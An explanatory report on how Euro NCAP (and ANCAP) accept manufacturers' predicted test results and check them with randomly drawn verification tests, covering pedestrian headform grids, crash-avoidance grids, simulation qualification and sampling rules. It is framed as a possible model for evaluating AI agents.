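# Random verification of manufacturers' predicted results in vehicle safety ratings, and whether it could work for AI agents

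## Why rating bodies test a sample and take the rest from manufacturers

A consumer safety rating is a published score, usually in stars, that lets car buyers compare how well new models protect people in a crash and, increasingly, how well they avoid one. The rating body, which publishes the score, has laboratories test each model, but some parts of a modern rating cover too many test conditions for any laboratory to run them all on every car. For those parts, the European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP) asks the manufacturer to predict the result for every condition. It then physically tests a small random sample and adjusts the score based on the results. People who evaluate AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, also face far more conditions than they can test, so the car procedure is worth examining as a possible model.

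### Ratings and type approval

Before a manufacturer can sell a new model in Europe, a public authority has to certify that the vehicle type meets the safety regulations. This process, called type approval, results in either a pass or a fail. Hobbs and McDonough point out in *Development of the European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP)* that the law sets only a minimum standard, so a manufacturer that meets it has no legal reason to do better.

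A rating grades the cars above that minimum. Euro NCAP's early frontal crash test differed from the one in the European directive only in its impact speed and in the child dummies on the back seat, but it rated each region of the body by colour, from green down to red, instead of giving a pass or a fail. The border between the two worst colours, brown and red, was mostly set at limits that a European expert committee had developed for legislation, so a car that only just met those limits scored near the bottom of Euro NCAP's scale. Ratings can also go further on a feature that the law already requires. Speed assistance has been mandatory in new vehicle types since 2022. Euro NCAP's 2026 scheme adds a check on real roads that the system's speed-limit information is accurate, as the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) reports in *Euro NCAP* (2026).

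Taking part is voluntary, and most manufacturers were hostile at first. Hobbs and McDonough give the commercial reason why manufacturers began to cooperate: buyers use crash results when choosing a car, so a firm that does well can gain market share. Refusing also offered little protection, because Euro NCAP could rate a car without the manufacturer's approval. Its sponsors, then the European Commission, three governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups, chose which models to test, and Euro NCAP usually bought the cars anonymously from ordinary dealers.

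A voluntary scheme cannot, however, order a firm to hand over its engineering data. Any method that relies on such data needs an incentive for firms to supply it and a fallback for those that do not.

### A car front with some 270 marks

Under Euro NCAP's *Crash Protection Vulnerable Road User Impacts Protocol* (2025), a technician marks a grid of points on a car's bonnet, windscreen and front roof edge. The technician holds one end of a tape measure on the ground below the bumper, wraps the tape up over the bonnet, and marks a row every 100 mm from 1,000 mm to 2,500 mm, which makes sixteen rows. Points within a row are also 100 mm apart, and the labelling runs to eight columns on either side of the centreline, so a wide car can have about 270 points. Each point has its own label. For example, C,3,-5 is in the zone for children and small adults, three rows behind the first and five columns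 to the left of centre.

Each grid point stands for a place where the head of a pedestrian or cyclist might land. The laboratory tests a point by firing a headform, an artificial head with sensors inside, at it at a speed of 40 km/h. It uses the measured acceleration to compute HIC15, a head injury criterion taken over at most 15 milliseconds, where a higher number means a worse injury. Euro NCAP sorts the values into five colours, from green (below 650) to red (1,700 and above). Head impacts account for 10 of the 20 points a car can earn for protecting people outside it in a collision.

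Under Euro NCAP's *Crash Protection Vulnerable Road User Impact* (2026), the July 2026 version now in force, the manufacturer submits a predicted HIC15 value or colour for every grid point before anyone marks or tests the car. Euro NCAP's secretariat then picks ten points at random, or up to twenty if the manufacturer pays for the extra ones, and the laboratory strikes each in a verification test to check the prediction. On a grid of 270 points, ten tests cover less than 4 per cent. For most of the remaining points, Euro NCAP bases the score on the manufacturer's predictions, scaled up or down by a correction factor that it calculates from the tests.

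### How Euro NCAP came to rely on predictions

Hobbs and McDonough describe Euro NCAP's early pedestrian tests, in which the assessor struck each car eighteen times, twelve of them with headforms, and had to seek out structures likely to injure a pedestrian. Most cars of the time protected pedestrians poorly, and a manufacturer that had softened one part of a bonnet gained nothing if the assessor aimed elsewhere. From its third phase of testing, Euro NCAP let manufacturers choose nearly half of the sites so that they could earn credit for the areas they had improved.

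Euro NCAP's *Pedestrian Protocol* (version 5.3.1, 2011) is a later form of the same approach. The laboratory divided the head-impact surface into twelve areas, six for child heads and six for adult heads, and each area into quarters. Technicians opened the bonnet and looked for hard parts close beneath the skin, such as hinges, wiper spindles, the battery or the tops of the suspension. They aimed one strike at the most dangerous spot in each area. Euro NCAP limited the strikes to twelve "to reduce the test programme size". A manufacturer who thought one bad spot misrepresented an area could nominate up to three of that area's remaining quarters and pay for one more strike there, but Euro NCAP again picked the worst place within them. Some surfaces needed no strike. Euro NCAP counted windscreen glass with nothing behind it as green, and counted the pillars beside it as red unless the manufacturer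 had data showing otherwise.

By February 2013, Euro NCAP had switched to manufacturers' predictions. Its *Pedestrian Testing Protocol* (2013) already contains the main features of the current method: the 100 mm grid (which then ended at 2,100 mm), a prediction for every point, the same five colours, and ten randomly chosen tests, with up to ten more at the manufacturer's expense.

Euro NCAP gave no reason there for the change, but saving money is unlikely to have been the only motive, because the laboratory's workload stayed roughly the same. The old procedure allowed twelve strikes, and another twelve if the manufacturer paid. The new one allowed ten, another ten if the manufacturer paid, and up to eight on spots that the manufacturer had declared unpredictable. The results became much more detailed, going from one or two per area to one for every 100 mm of the car front. Euro NCAP probably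 wanted a score that reflected the whole surface but could not afford to have a laboratory strike all of it.

Version 5.3.1, the 2011 procedure, is still the fallback when a manufacturer sends no predictions. In 2013, the sponsor (whoever paid for the car's assessment) could instead have the laboratory strike every grid point. The July 2026 protocol provides only for the 2011 procedure, with the surface extended to 2,500 mm and with current headforms and injury limits. Under that procedure, the laboratory looks for the worst spot in each area and judges the area by it. Manufacturers therefore have good reason to supply predictions if their cars perform better on average than at their worst points, which must be true of nearly all of them.

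Euro NCAP uses random checks for only some of the areas that have grids. The leg-impact areas had grid points by the December 2013 edition of the *Pedestrian Testing Protocol*, but the 2026 protocol tests them in a fixed pattern. The secretariat chooses either the centre point or its neighbour as the start, and the laboratory strikes every second point outward from there. Each untested point gets the worse of the results beside it. The leg grid is a single line across the bumper, and the laboratory may treat the two halves of the car as mirror images, so a line that reaches eight points either side of the centre needs only four or five strikes. With so few points to test, Euro NCAP has little need for the manufacturer's predictions.

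Prediction grids later covered the car's behaviour as well as its surface. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) brakes the car by itself when it detects a likely collision, and how well it works depends on the circumstances of the approach. By February 2019, Euro NCAP's *Test Protocol* (2019) for car-to-car AEB required predictions for both stationary targets and targets moving at a constant speed. It required a predicted colour for every combination of test speed and overlap, the share of the car's width that lines up with the target vehicle. Each cell in this grid is a set of test conditions rather than a place on the bonnet. Euro NCAP's July 2026 protocol, *Crash Avoidance Low Speed Collisions* (2026), has separate parts for performance predictions and verification tests, and its scenarios include pedestrians, cyclists and motorcycles as well as cars.

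ANCAP, which rates new cars for Australia and New Zealand, is the programme that follows Euro NCAP most closely. Its *Assessment Protocol* (2017), the first it issued for pedestrian protection, combined manufacturer data with random checks in the same way and reproduced Euro NCAP's drawings of left-hand-drive cars. ANCAP (2025) also pairs predictions with verification tests for crash avoidance. ANCAP (2026), the August 2026 protocol for people outside the car, has almost the same contents and the same division of points as the version Euro NCAP issued a month earlier. A weakness in the method would therefore affect both ratings.

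### Test everything, test chosen points, or check a sample

A rating body that wants to score a large grid can have the laboratory test all of it. Manufacturers then have no prediction to inflate and no untested spot to neglect, so their best response is to improve the car wherever it is weak. The drawback is cost. Euro NCAP's protocols contain no prices, but testing 270 points instead of ten takes 27 times as many headform strikes, and those strikes do damage. Before each new test, technicians must replace any part whose damage would affect the result, which can mean fitting a new bonnet.

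Full testing is more realistic where a single run costs little and the results follow a pattern. In Euro NCAP's 2019 AEB protocol, it was the fallback for manufacturers who sent no predictions, and the laboratory could skip some speeds. After each complete stop, the laboratory raised the speed by 10 km/h. After a collision, it lowered the speed by 5 km/h, then raised it in steps of 5 km/h, and it stopped testing once the car was losing less than 5 km/h before impact. A car that always stopped for a stationary target between 10 and 50 km/h therefore needed only five runs at each overlap to cover the grid's nine speeds. Laboratories can't skip points on a bonnet in the same way, because a soft panel can have a hard hinge directly beside it.

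Testing a few chosen points costs little and requires no cooperation from the manufacturer. If the points are the same for every car and known beforehand, though, a manufacturer can improve only those points. If the laboratory looks for the worst spots, as it did under version 5.3.1, the manufacturer has every reason to remove them but gains little from improving anything else. Under that method, a bonnet with one hard hinge or bracket in each area and soft metal everywhere else could score no better than one that is hard throughout, unless the manufacturer paid for extra strikes. The result also depends on the assessor's judgement. Euro NCAP offered its list of likely structures only as a guide and chose the exact aiming point itself, so two competent assessors could have struck the same car in different places.

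Accepting predictions and checking a random sample costs the rating body about as much as testing a few chosen points. Much of the remaining expense moves to the manufacturer, which has to produce a value for every grid point, by simulation or by its own tests. This presumably adds little expense for a large firm that simulates pedestrian impacts during development. A small firm may find it a heavy burden, and the 2011 fallback gives it a real alternative. The rating body gets a score for the whole surface, and manufacturers have no incentive to favour particular spots, because the secretariat can pick any eligible point at random. Manufacturers have to submit their predictions before the draw, because one that already knew the ten points could predict those honestly and inflate all the others.

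Relying on predictions also tempts manufacturers to report an orange point as yellow and hope it isn't tested. With ten tests on 270 eligible points, any single inflated prediction has about a 1 in 27 chance of being tested with a headform. How far a rating body can trust the untested points depends on the evidence it demands for the predictions and on how much a manufacturer loses when a test result doesn't match a prediction.

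## What manufacturers must declare, and with what evidence

Euro NCAP accepts the colour a manufacturer declares for most cells in its crash-avoidance grids without supporting evidence, because the laboratory may test those cells itself. It asks for evidence mainly for collisions too dangerous to stage and for conditions, such as fog, that are hard to reproduce on a track, because the laboratory rarely or never tests these. If a manufacturer chooses to derive its colours from simulations, Euro NCAP checks the simulation as well as the colours and treats failed tests more leniently.

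### The crash-avoidance grids

Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (version 1.2, July 2026) gives each kind of collision, called a scenario, its own grid. In one of the simplest scenarios, the test car approaches a stationary target car from behind, and the grid has 56 cells. Its eight rows are test speeds from 10 to 80 km/h. Its seven columns are impact locations, the points across the test car's width where the middle of the target's rear would hit if the test car did nothing. At 50 per cent the two cars line up fully, 0 per cent is the edge nearest the kerb, and 100 per cent is the opposite edge. The columns run from -25 to 125 per cent, so in the outermost ones only the corners of the two cars would meet.

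At junctions, most cells combine the car's speed with the other vehicle's speed instead. Other scenarios have a motorcyclist, pedestrian or cyclist as the target, and some take place at night. The grids for the protocol's 27 scenarios have about 900 cells in total.

Euro NCAP divides the cells into a Standard Range, which contains the most basic and controlled form of each scenario, and an Extended Range, which adds other speeds and impact locations. In junction scenarios where another vehicle crosses the car's path, a row of three parked vehicles hides the approaching car or motorcycle in the Standard Range, while the view is open in the Extended Range. Of the 60 points for frontal collisions, 80 per cent are for the Standard Range, 10 per cent for the Extended Range, and 10 per cent for the variations known as robustness layers.

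In remarks quoted in CarExpert's *Euro NCAP to stop automakers gaming crash tests with real world testing*, Euro NCAP said it defines whole ranges to get away from "single point optimisations", in which a manufacturer tunes the car to a few known tests. It also wants to be free to test any speed or configuration within those ranges.

### What each colour means

The manufacturer declares a colour for each cell, and the colour's meaning depends on the scenario. In rear-end scenarios, and in most of those with pedestrians and cyclists, it stands for a range of impact speeds. In Euro NCAP's example, a car approaches a stationary motorcycle at 60 km/h. Green means that the car avoids contact, yellow that it hits the motorcycle at up to 10 km/h, orange at up to 20 km/h, brown at up to 30 km/h, and red at any higher speed.

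In head-on scenarios, the colours show how much speed the car loses before impact, because its own braking can't stop the oncoming car. When the car turns across someone's path, or crosses another vehicle's path at a junction, the only colours are green for no contact and red for any contact. Some cells test a warning to the driver about a pedestrian or cyclist ahead. These are green if the warning comes at least 1.7 seconds before the collision would happen, and red otherwise.

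In the Standard Range, a green cell earns full credit, yellow three quarters, orange half, brown a quarter and red nothing. In the Extended Range, every colour except red earns full credit, and the car passes a verification test if it matches or beats its prediction. A manufacturer that expects green in an Extended Range cell with five colours loses no points by predicting brown, which is much easier to achieve, so predictions in this range may understate what the car can do.

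The manufacturer also makes some choices about how the laboratory tests the car. When the car approaches a stationary car or motorcycle at 60 km/h or more, the manufacturer decides whether the laboratory tests the automatic braking or the warning to the driver. In a warning test, a robot presses the brake 1.2 seconds after the warning, to allow for a driver's reaction time. Manufacturers can also claim Extended Range cells for cars that avoid a collision by steering within their lane, but they must explain the function and supply the test method that the laboratory will use.

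### Robustness layers

A robustness layer adds one complication to a standard test. Five of the layers in Euro NCAP's protocol concern how the car and the target move. In four of them, the target may travel at a slightly different speed, brake harder or more gently, start from another place, or face another way. In the fifth, a human driver takes over the steering and speed from the robots a few seconds before the expected impact. The changes are small. For example, a crossing vehicle may go 5 km/h faster or slower, or the laboratory may turn a stationary car by 10 degrees one way or 20 the other.

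The other eight layers concern what the car's sensors can detect. They are an unusual type of target (such as a van or scooter), an unusual appearance, bad weather or dirt, darkness, low sun, headlamp glare, a cluttered background, and a different arrangement of the objects that hide the target.

Six to ten layers apply in each scenario, and the manufacturer chooses which to claim. Each claimed layer earns an equal share of the scenario's robustness points if the car has at least half of the available Standard Range score. When the target is a stationary car, eight layers share 0.15 points, so each is worth less than 0.02, but several layers apply in every scenario and can earn points in each.

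### Five kinds of evidence

Euro NCAP requires the manufacturer to supply its predictions before any testing begins, preferably with the test car. If the manufacturer sends none, the laboratory follows an approach that the secretariat defines but the protocol doesn't describe.

| Evidence | What the manufacturer supplies | Where Euro NCAP accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-claim | A colour, with no further evidence | Standard Range, Extended Range, and layers that change the target's movement |
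| Virtual testing | Predictions from a simulation that must agree with physical tests | The same places, and corner cases |
| In-house test data | Recordings from the manufacturer's own track tests | Corner cases only |
| Field data | Findings from driving on real roads | Layers that challenge the sensors |
| System overriding conditions | The driver inputs, such as turning the wheel sharply, that override the system | The layer with a human driver |

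A manufacturer may have run hundreds of tests to arrive at the colours it claims, but Euro NCAP doesn't ask to see those tests. It therefore can't tell a careful prediction from a careless one until the laboratory tests some of the cells.

A manufacturer that uses simulation for the Standard or Extended Range must use it for every case it claims in that range. Without this rule, it could simulate only the cells where its model works well and self-claim the others. If the manufacturer also uses simulation to claim a layer that changes the target's movement in the Standard Range, it must submit results with and without the change, so Euro NCAP can see what difference the layer makes.

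Field data must show that the system can detect and classify objects in the claimed condition, or that it reaches a particular level of performance there. The laboratory doesn't routinely test any of the eight sensor layers, but the secretariat may ask for tests of four: darkness, headlamp glare, clutter and changed obstructions. When the target is a stationary car, eight layers apply and six of them are sensor layers, so three quarters of the available robustness credit depends on data the manufacturer gathered itself.

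A system that often brakes without cause could still do very well in these tests. Euro NCAP therefore requires more evidence if a car travelling at 40 km/h or more reduces its speed by over 35 km/h. The manufacturer must then supply a dossier showing that the system rarely brakes unnecessarily in real driving, which Euro NCAP may check with scenarios in which the car should not react.

### Corner cases

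Euro NCAP leaves some cells, which it calls "corner cases", out of regular verification testing because the platforms that carry the targets can't manage the manoeuvre or because a failed test could injure someone or wreck equipment. All head-on cells are corner cases. So are cells in which the car follows another car that brakes from more than 100 km/h, or a motorcycle that brakes from more than 80 km/h, and junction cells in which another vehicle approaches at more than 60 km/h. Together they make up about 125 of the 900 cells.

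If the manufacturer claims performance in any of these cells, the secretariat picks some of the claimed cells at random and asks for evidence, either from virtual testing or from the manufacturer's own track tests. For each of the two head-on scenarios, it picks four Standard Range cells and two Extended Range cells. A manufacturer that relies on track tests must therefore either have recordings for every corner case it claims or be ready to produce them for the ones the secretariat picks.

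The random draw makes it harder for manufacturers to submit only their most flattering results, but they still produce both the claim and the evidence for it. Euro NCAP reserves the right to test any corner case physically. How much this deters overclaiming depends on how often Euro NCAP uses that right. The practical obstacles to physically testing the most dangerous cells also remain.

A manufacturer that supports its corner cases with simulation must also simulate every other cell in the scenario. The laboratory can then check the same simulation model against physical tests where these are possible, such as in the slower cells for a braking motorcycle. The requirement doesn't help with head-on collisions, where every cell is a corner case.

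### The headform grid

Euro NCAP's headform grid has three equally wide colour bands between green and red. Yellow covers HIC15 values from 650 to just under 1,000, orange from 1,000 to just under 1,350, and brown from 1,350 to just under 1,700. The manufacturer supplies the coordinates of the points along with its predictions. The laboratory compares three of them with its own marks and expects agreement within 10 mm, since it might otherwise test a prediction at the wrong spot.

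Euro NCAP requires no evidence for an ordinary headform prediction, so in crash-avoidance terms it is a self-claim. It does require evidence to change the default red rating of points on the roof and on the A-pillars, which stand on either side of the windscreen. For the roof, the manufacturer must show that it isn't red at 40 km/h. For the pillars, it must show that they have a protective feature such as an external airbag. Default red points don't enter the random draw because there is no prediction to check.

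The manufacturer may colour a point blue if it can't predict the result there. Euro NCAP allows this only on the plastic panel at the foot of the windscreen, the wiper arms and windscreen base, the headlamp glazing, and parts designed to break away. A headlamp cover, for instance, might crack in one test and hold in the next. The manufacturer must justify each blue point with test results or simulations that show the unpredictable behaviour. It may group blue points into zones of one or two neighbouring points, with at most eight zones on the car. The laboratory tests one point in each zone and applies the result to the whole zone.

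Blue points let the manufacturer avoid making a prediction it doesn't believe. The limit of eight zones stops it from shifting much of its work to the laboratory. In Euro NCAP's worked example, only 3 of the grid's 259 points are blue. Another 11 are red by default, and the protocol treats 8 pillar points separately. The other 237 have ordinary predictions, more than two thirds of them green or yellow.

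Some cars have a bonnet that springs up when sensors detect a pedestrian, leaving more room between the bonnet and the hard parts beneath it. For these cars, the manufacturer simulates how long the heads of pedestrians of different sizes take to reach the car, and the results help determine how the laboratory runs the headform tests. If the manufacturer can show that the bonnet rises fully before the smallest relevant pedestrian's head arrives, and stays up, the laboratory raises the bonnet before firing the headform. Otherwise, the laboratory has to trigger the bonnet during some of the tests.

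Striking a bonnet that is already up doesn't test whether it rises in time, so Euro NCAP also requires at least three physical tests of the sensors and must carry out or witness at least one of them. The manufacturer must also supply predictions for an impact just below the speed at which the bonnet deploys. In the area the system affects, no point predicted green, yellow or orange at 40 km/h may exceed a HIC15 of 1,350 at this lower speed, and at least two thirds of the points must stay at or below 1,000. The secretariat can have up to three random points tested to check this. If the car doesn't meet these limits, the laboratory runs all the pedestrian tests with the bonnet down.

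### How a simulation qualifies

Correctly predicting the colour of one tested cell is little evidence that the predictions for neighbouring cells are correct. A simulation that reproduces when and how hard the car brakes gives more reason to trust its results for those cells. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving & Crash Avoidance Virtual Testing* (2025) therefore requires manufacturers to compare simulated and physical tests in-house before making predictions, and again on the cells that Euro NCAP selects.

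Euro NCAP sorts the frontal scenarios into three clusters, and the in-house qualification uses one main reference scenario for each. In the longitudinal reference scenario, where the car and target travel along the same line, the test car approaches a stationary car from behind. In the turning scenario, the test car turns across the path of an oncoming car. In the crossing scenario, an adult pedestrian walks out from the near side. The manufacturer has to cover certain marked cells in each reference grid, plus three to five others in the longitudinal and crossing grids. It also submits a dossier describing the simulation, including its sensors.

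The manufacturer then simulates the range it wants to claim and submits the colours. After Euro NCAP selects cells for verification, the manufacturer uploads the detailed simulation data for those cells, and the laboratory runs the physical tests. A Euro NCAP server compares the simulation data with the test results.

The first comparison uses ISO/TS 18571, an international specification for rating how closely two curves agree, with 1 as a perfect match. Here the curves show the car's acceleration along its direction of travel. The server shifts the simulated curve in time so that automatic braking begins at the same moment in both, then compares them from 0.2 seconds before braking until the end of whichever test finishes first. The simulation must score at least 0.5.

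Because of the time shift, this score can't show whether the simulated car braked too early or too late. Euro NCAP checks the timing separately, along with other key results:

| Cluster | Start of braking | Warning | Impact speed | Remaining distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longitudinal | ±0.2 s | ±0.2 s | ±1 m/s | ±1 m |
| Turning | ±0.2 s | ±0.2 s | ±1 m/s | no limit set |
| Crossing | ±0.25 s | ±0.5 s | ±1 m/s | no limit set |

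At 50 km/h, a car travels almost 3 metres in 0.2 seconds. An error of 1 m/s is 3.6 km/h, more than a third of the width of a 10 km/h colour band. A simulation can meet these limits and still predict the wrong colour, so Euro NCAP also needs the colour check.

The limits apply only in the Standard Range. In the Extended Range, the simulation has to meet only the curve score. The simulated car could therefore start braking half a second too early, and the simulation would still qualify if the rest of the braking had roughly the right shape. The laboratory would notice the error only if it also changed the colour of a cell the laboratory tested.

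At least 75 per cent of the verification tests in a cluster must meet the criteria. The longitudinal cluster has eight scenarios that the laboratory can test, normally with five tests each. If a manufacturer simulated all eight and the laboratory ran all 40 tests, all ten tests in the two motorcycle scenarios could miss the criteria. Euro NCAP would still accept the simulation for the whole cluster, including those two scenarios, if the other 30 tests met them.

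The head-on scenarios, which account for 5 of the 60 points, also belong to the longitudinal cluster. The in-house qualification for that cluster uses a stationary car approached from behind, and the laboratory doesn't normally run head-on tests. A manufacturer can therefore support its head-on claims with a model that nobody has compared with a physical test against an oncoming car.

If a simulation doesn't meet the acceptance criteria, Euro NCAP may allow the manufacturer to simulate the cases again. If the model still doesn't meet them, Euro NCAP scores every scenario in the cluster as a self-claim. The manufacturer keeps its predictions but loses the more lenient treatment of failed tests. It therefore scores no worse than if it had sent only colours, though it has still paid for the simulation work.

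The required curve score and all the permitted errors are provisional. Euro NCAP put them in square brackets in the March 2025 text, which applies from January 2026, to show that it still has to confirm them with more data. The 75 per cent rule has no brackets. Euro NCAP doesn't appear to have published a later version of the text.

### Perfect perception

In these simulations, Euro NCAP allows the manufacturer to assume perfect perception. The virtual sensors must have the same positions, ranges and viewing angles as the real ones, but the simulation treats the existence of any object within their idealised field of view as certain. Objects appear once they have been classified as the physical sensors would classify them. The braking software only has to be "similar" to the real car's, and the manufacturer may simplify the car's movement as long as the model keeps the characteristics that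 matter in the test.

The simulation therefore tests what the car does after it has recognised a hazard. It can't show that a camera loses sight of a cyclist for half a second, or that the software mistakes a pedestrian in a long coat for a post. Two cars with identical braking software could produce the same simulated results even if one had a worse camera that missed one pedestrian in ten.

The physical verification tests use the real sensors, but mostly in easy conditions. The laboratory runs them on a dry track in clear weather, with standard targets and no nearby objects that could confuse the sensors, although some scenarios take place at night or include parked cars that hide the target. Euro NCAP relies on the manufacturer's field data for rain, low sun or unusual-looking pedestrians. Excellent simulation scores are good evidence about braking decisions, but they don't measure how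 often the car would recognise the hazard.

### Crash simulations submitted before the tests

Euro NCAP also uses simulations to rate how well a car protects its occupants. The 2026 assessments cover more body sizes, from children to taller adults, using a combination of full crash tests, sled tests and simulations. In a sled test, the laboratory mounts the relevant parts of the car on a sled and reproduces crash forces on the dummies without destroying a whole car. *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme* explains that the range is wider because, after work on the most common and straightforward impacts, further improvement depends on accounting for differences between occupants.

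Under Euro NCAP's *Crash Protection Virtual Testing Protocol* (2025), the manufacturer simulates a set of predefined crashes and submits the results at least two weeks before the sled tests. Euro NCAP checks that the data are complete and issues a reference number, which the laboratory must display on the sled so that it is visible in every video. The laboratory then physically tests two of the crashes. If the simulations of those two match the tests well enough, Euro NCAP uses the manufacturer's results for the crashes that were only simulated.

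In the crash-avoidance procedure, the manufacturer also uploads its simulation data before the physical test, but Euro NCAP sets no minimum interval between the two. The crash-protection rules are also stricter about later changes. The manufacturer must use exactly the same model throughout. If the comparison fails, it must show that the conditions of the physical test caused the difference, and it may then adjust only the dummy's starting position, the compression of the seat, the position of the belt, and the curve that describes the crash forces. It can't alter the airbag or the material properties to make the results fit. For crash avoidance, Euro NCAP requires a consistent model but doesn't list the changes it permits for a repeat simulation.

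The required agreement is still loose. The curve score for each relevant sensor must exceed 0.5, and Euro NCAP compares each injury measure as a percentage of its limit. If a measure reaches at least 50 per cent of its limit in the sled test, the simulated value must differ by less than 30 percentage points. A chest measurement at 80 per cent of the limit in the test could therefore be between 50 and 110 per cent in the simulation. Unlike in the crash-avoidance grids, manufacturers know in advance which two crashes the laboratory will test, so they can put most of their effort into modelling those two.

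## Drawing the test points and running the tests

After a manufacturer submits its predictions, Euro NCAP's secretariat randomly chooses which ones the laboratory will test. The laboratory tests up to seven cells per scenario in frontal crash avoidance and strikes ten to twenty points on the car in the headform test. The manufacturer can't choose any of these, even the ones it pays for. A result that misses the predicted colour by a small margin still counts as a match, and in crash avoidance the manufacturer can pay for two more runs after a failure.

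### The draw

For frontal collisions, Euro NCAP draws the cells separately for each scenario, usually three from the Standard Range and two from the Extended Range. In the two scenarios where a car or motorcycle crosses the test car's path at a junction, it draws five from the Standard Range instead of three. The laboratory physically tests 25 scenarios, for a total of 79 Standard Range tests and 50 Extended Range tests. If the manufacturer claims every cell outside the corner cases, the laboratory tests about one in six of them, a far larger share than in the headform test.

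The sponsor of the car's assessment pays for the ten standard headform tests. Euro NCAP lets a manufacturer pay for more, but the manufacturer must say how many when it submits its predictions, so it can't buy more tests after seeing a bad result to dilute it. The secretariat selects all the points at the same time, whoever pays for them, so extra tests enlarge the sample without biasing it in the manufacturer's favour. A manufacturer that trusts its predictions may still want extra tests, because one odd result counts about half as much among twenty tests as among ten.

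The secretariat draws the test points and the laboratory runs the tests, so the staff who work with the manufacturer at the test site don't choose the points. The rules for the draw give the manufacturer no way to check that it was random.

Random samples have replaced full testing in some scenarios. Euro NCAP's earlier car-to-car protocol (2022) used a random sample only when the target car was stationary or moving at a steady speed. The sponsor paid for ten braking tests and five warning tests, and the manufacturer could add up to ten of each. When another car crossed the test car's path, the laboratory tested every combination of speeds for which the manufacturer predicted a score, which could require 30 braking tests. Under the 2026 protocol, the laboratory tests at most seven cells in that scenario.

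### Matching the predicted colours

Euro NCAP chooses test cells in proportion to the predicted colours, a method called proportional stratified sampling. If a manufacturer predicts green for two thirds of the eligible cells in a scenario, about two of the three Standard Range tests should be on green cells.

Euro NCAP doesn't explain the choice, but the method makes the result depend less on luck. A draw that ignored colour could put six of the ten headform tests on red points, and the laboratory would learn little about the green and yellow points, which provide most of the score. Luck matters especially in the headform test because Euro NCAP uses the sample to scale the whole prediction. If all ten tests fell on red points, the sample's predicted score would be zero, and Euro NCAP couldn't calculate a correction factor, because that requires dividing by the predicted score.

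The method also makes it hard for the manufacturer to steer tests away from a doubtful cell. Each colour gets tests in proportion to its number of eligible cells, so every eligible cell has roughly the same chance of being selected, whatever its colour.

With so few tests, the sample can only roughly match the proportions of predicted colours. In Euro NCAP's worked headform example, a sample of ten in exact proportion would have 2.7 green points, 4.1 yellow, 1.4 orange, 0.1 brown and 1.6 red. The actual sample has two green, five yellow, one orange, two red and no brown. The car has only three brown points, so few samples of ten would include one. If a crash-avoidance scenario has three Standard Range tests but its cells have four eligible colours, at least one colour goes untested in that range.

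Euro NCAP could instead concentrate the tests where it most suspects inflated predictions, such as at the highest speeds. That might catch more of them, but the results would no longer represent the rest of the grid unless Euro NCAP reweighted them.

### Cells left out of the draw

In crash avoidance, Euro NCAP never draws a red cell. Red cells earn no credit, so the manufacturer has no reason to predict red falsely, and excluding them means every test checks a claim that does earn credit. If the manufacturer claims credit for only six Standard Range cells in a scenario, three tests cover half of them. But Euro NCAP doesn't find out what the car does in the red cells, so it can't tell a car that falls just short of brown from one that doesn't react at all.

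In the headform test, points the manufacturer predicted would be red can still be drawn for testing. Euro NCAP can adjust this score up or down, so a red point that does better than predicted can raise it. But a test on a red point can't expose an inflated prediction. In the worked example, two tests were on red points, and both turned out red. That left eight tests to check predictions that added to the score.

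Euro NCAP excludes most green points in the middle of the windscreen from the draw. To qualify for exclusion, a point must have green predictions all around it, lie more than 165 mm from the solid strip around the windscreen frame, and have no camera or other structure behind it. The laboratory confirms which points qualify before the draw. At least one verification test must still fall on such a point, so the manufacturer can't assume the glass will go untested.

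Larger gaps come from the corner cases and the layers that challenge the car's sensors, because Euro NCAP relies mainly on the manufacturer's own evidence for both.

### One robustness layer per scenario

Euro NCAP adds a robustness layer to tests that the laboratory has to run anyway, because testing every layer separately would require many more runs. For each scenario, the secretariat randomly picks one claimed layer from those that change how the car or the target moves. The laboratory then runs the Standard Range tests with that layer added. If the car matches or beats its predicted colour each time, those runs confirm both the layer and the cells.

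If one result is worse than the predicted colour, the layer fails for that scenario. The laboratory repeats the test and runs the remaining Standard Range tests without the layer. The manufacturer loses the credit for the layer, but keeps the credit for the cell if the car achieves the predicted colour in the repeat.

Euro NCAP groups the scenarios by collision partner (car, motorcycle, pedestrian or cyclist). If a layer fails in two scenarios with the same partner, it counts as failed in all scenarios with that partner. For example, the layer with a human driver applies in five car-to-car scenarios. If that layer fails when the test car approaches a stationary car and again when the test car turns across the path of an oncoming car, it counts as failed in all five.

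A single bad run fails a layer, and the manufacturer can't pay to repeat a test that includes a bad run. If a car passes 90 per cent of runs in a layer, and the runs are independent, it has a 73 per cent chance of passing three tests and a 59 per cent chance of passing five.

The chance that a claimed layer is the one tested depends on the scenario. When a pedestrian crosses straight in front of the car, four of these layers are available, so each has a one in four chance if the manufacturer claims them all. When the car approaches another car moving at a steady speed, only the layer with a human driver is available, so if the manufacturer claims that layer, it knows the laboratory will test it.

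In that scenario, the driver takes over the accelerator 8 seconds before the expected collision and the steering 4 seconds before. The driver has to hold a steady course without concentrating on the target, and may look at a phone or the car's screen to avoid reacting to it. A person can't aim the car as precisely as a robot, so the laboratory compares the result with the closest Standard Range cell.

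Euro NCAP's rules for judging the layers aren't entirely consistent. Under the general procedure, any drop from the predicted colour is a failure, but in the list of test conditions, any colour except red passes for some layers, such as the one in which the vehicle ahead brakes harder than usual. A drop from green to orange in that layer would fail under the general procedure but pass under the list.

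### Running the tests

The laboratory starts with a new car. If the manufacturer asks, the laboratory drives it for up to 100 km on ordinary roads so that the sensors can calibrate themselves. The laboratory also conditions the brakes and tyres, and may do up to ten low-speed runs to check that the system works.

In a braking test, the conditions must stay within set limits until the car's system reacts. The test car may exceed its nominal speed by up to 1 km/h and, on a straight path, stray up to 5 cm to either side. A pedestrian target must stay within 0.2 km/h of its set speed.

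Even differences within these limits can change the colour. Suppose a car approaches a stationary target at speed *v* and brakes at a constant rate *a*, starting a time *t* before the expected collision. Its impact speed *u* satisfies *u*² = *v*² − 2*avt*. If the car hits the target at 10 km/h after approaching at 60 km/h, then with the same *a* and *t* it would hit at almost 13 km/h after approaching at 61 km/h, enough to move the result from yellow to orange.

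Some cars adjust their warnings or braking to how attentive the driver seems. For these cars, the laboratory uses a distracted test driver or covers the driver-monitoring sensor, whichever lets the car perform at least as well as predicted. The verification tests therefore don't show how the car would respond to an attentive driver, for whom Euro NCAP allows later warnings and, in some Extended Range cells, no response.

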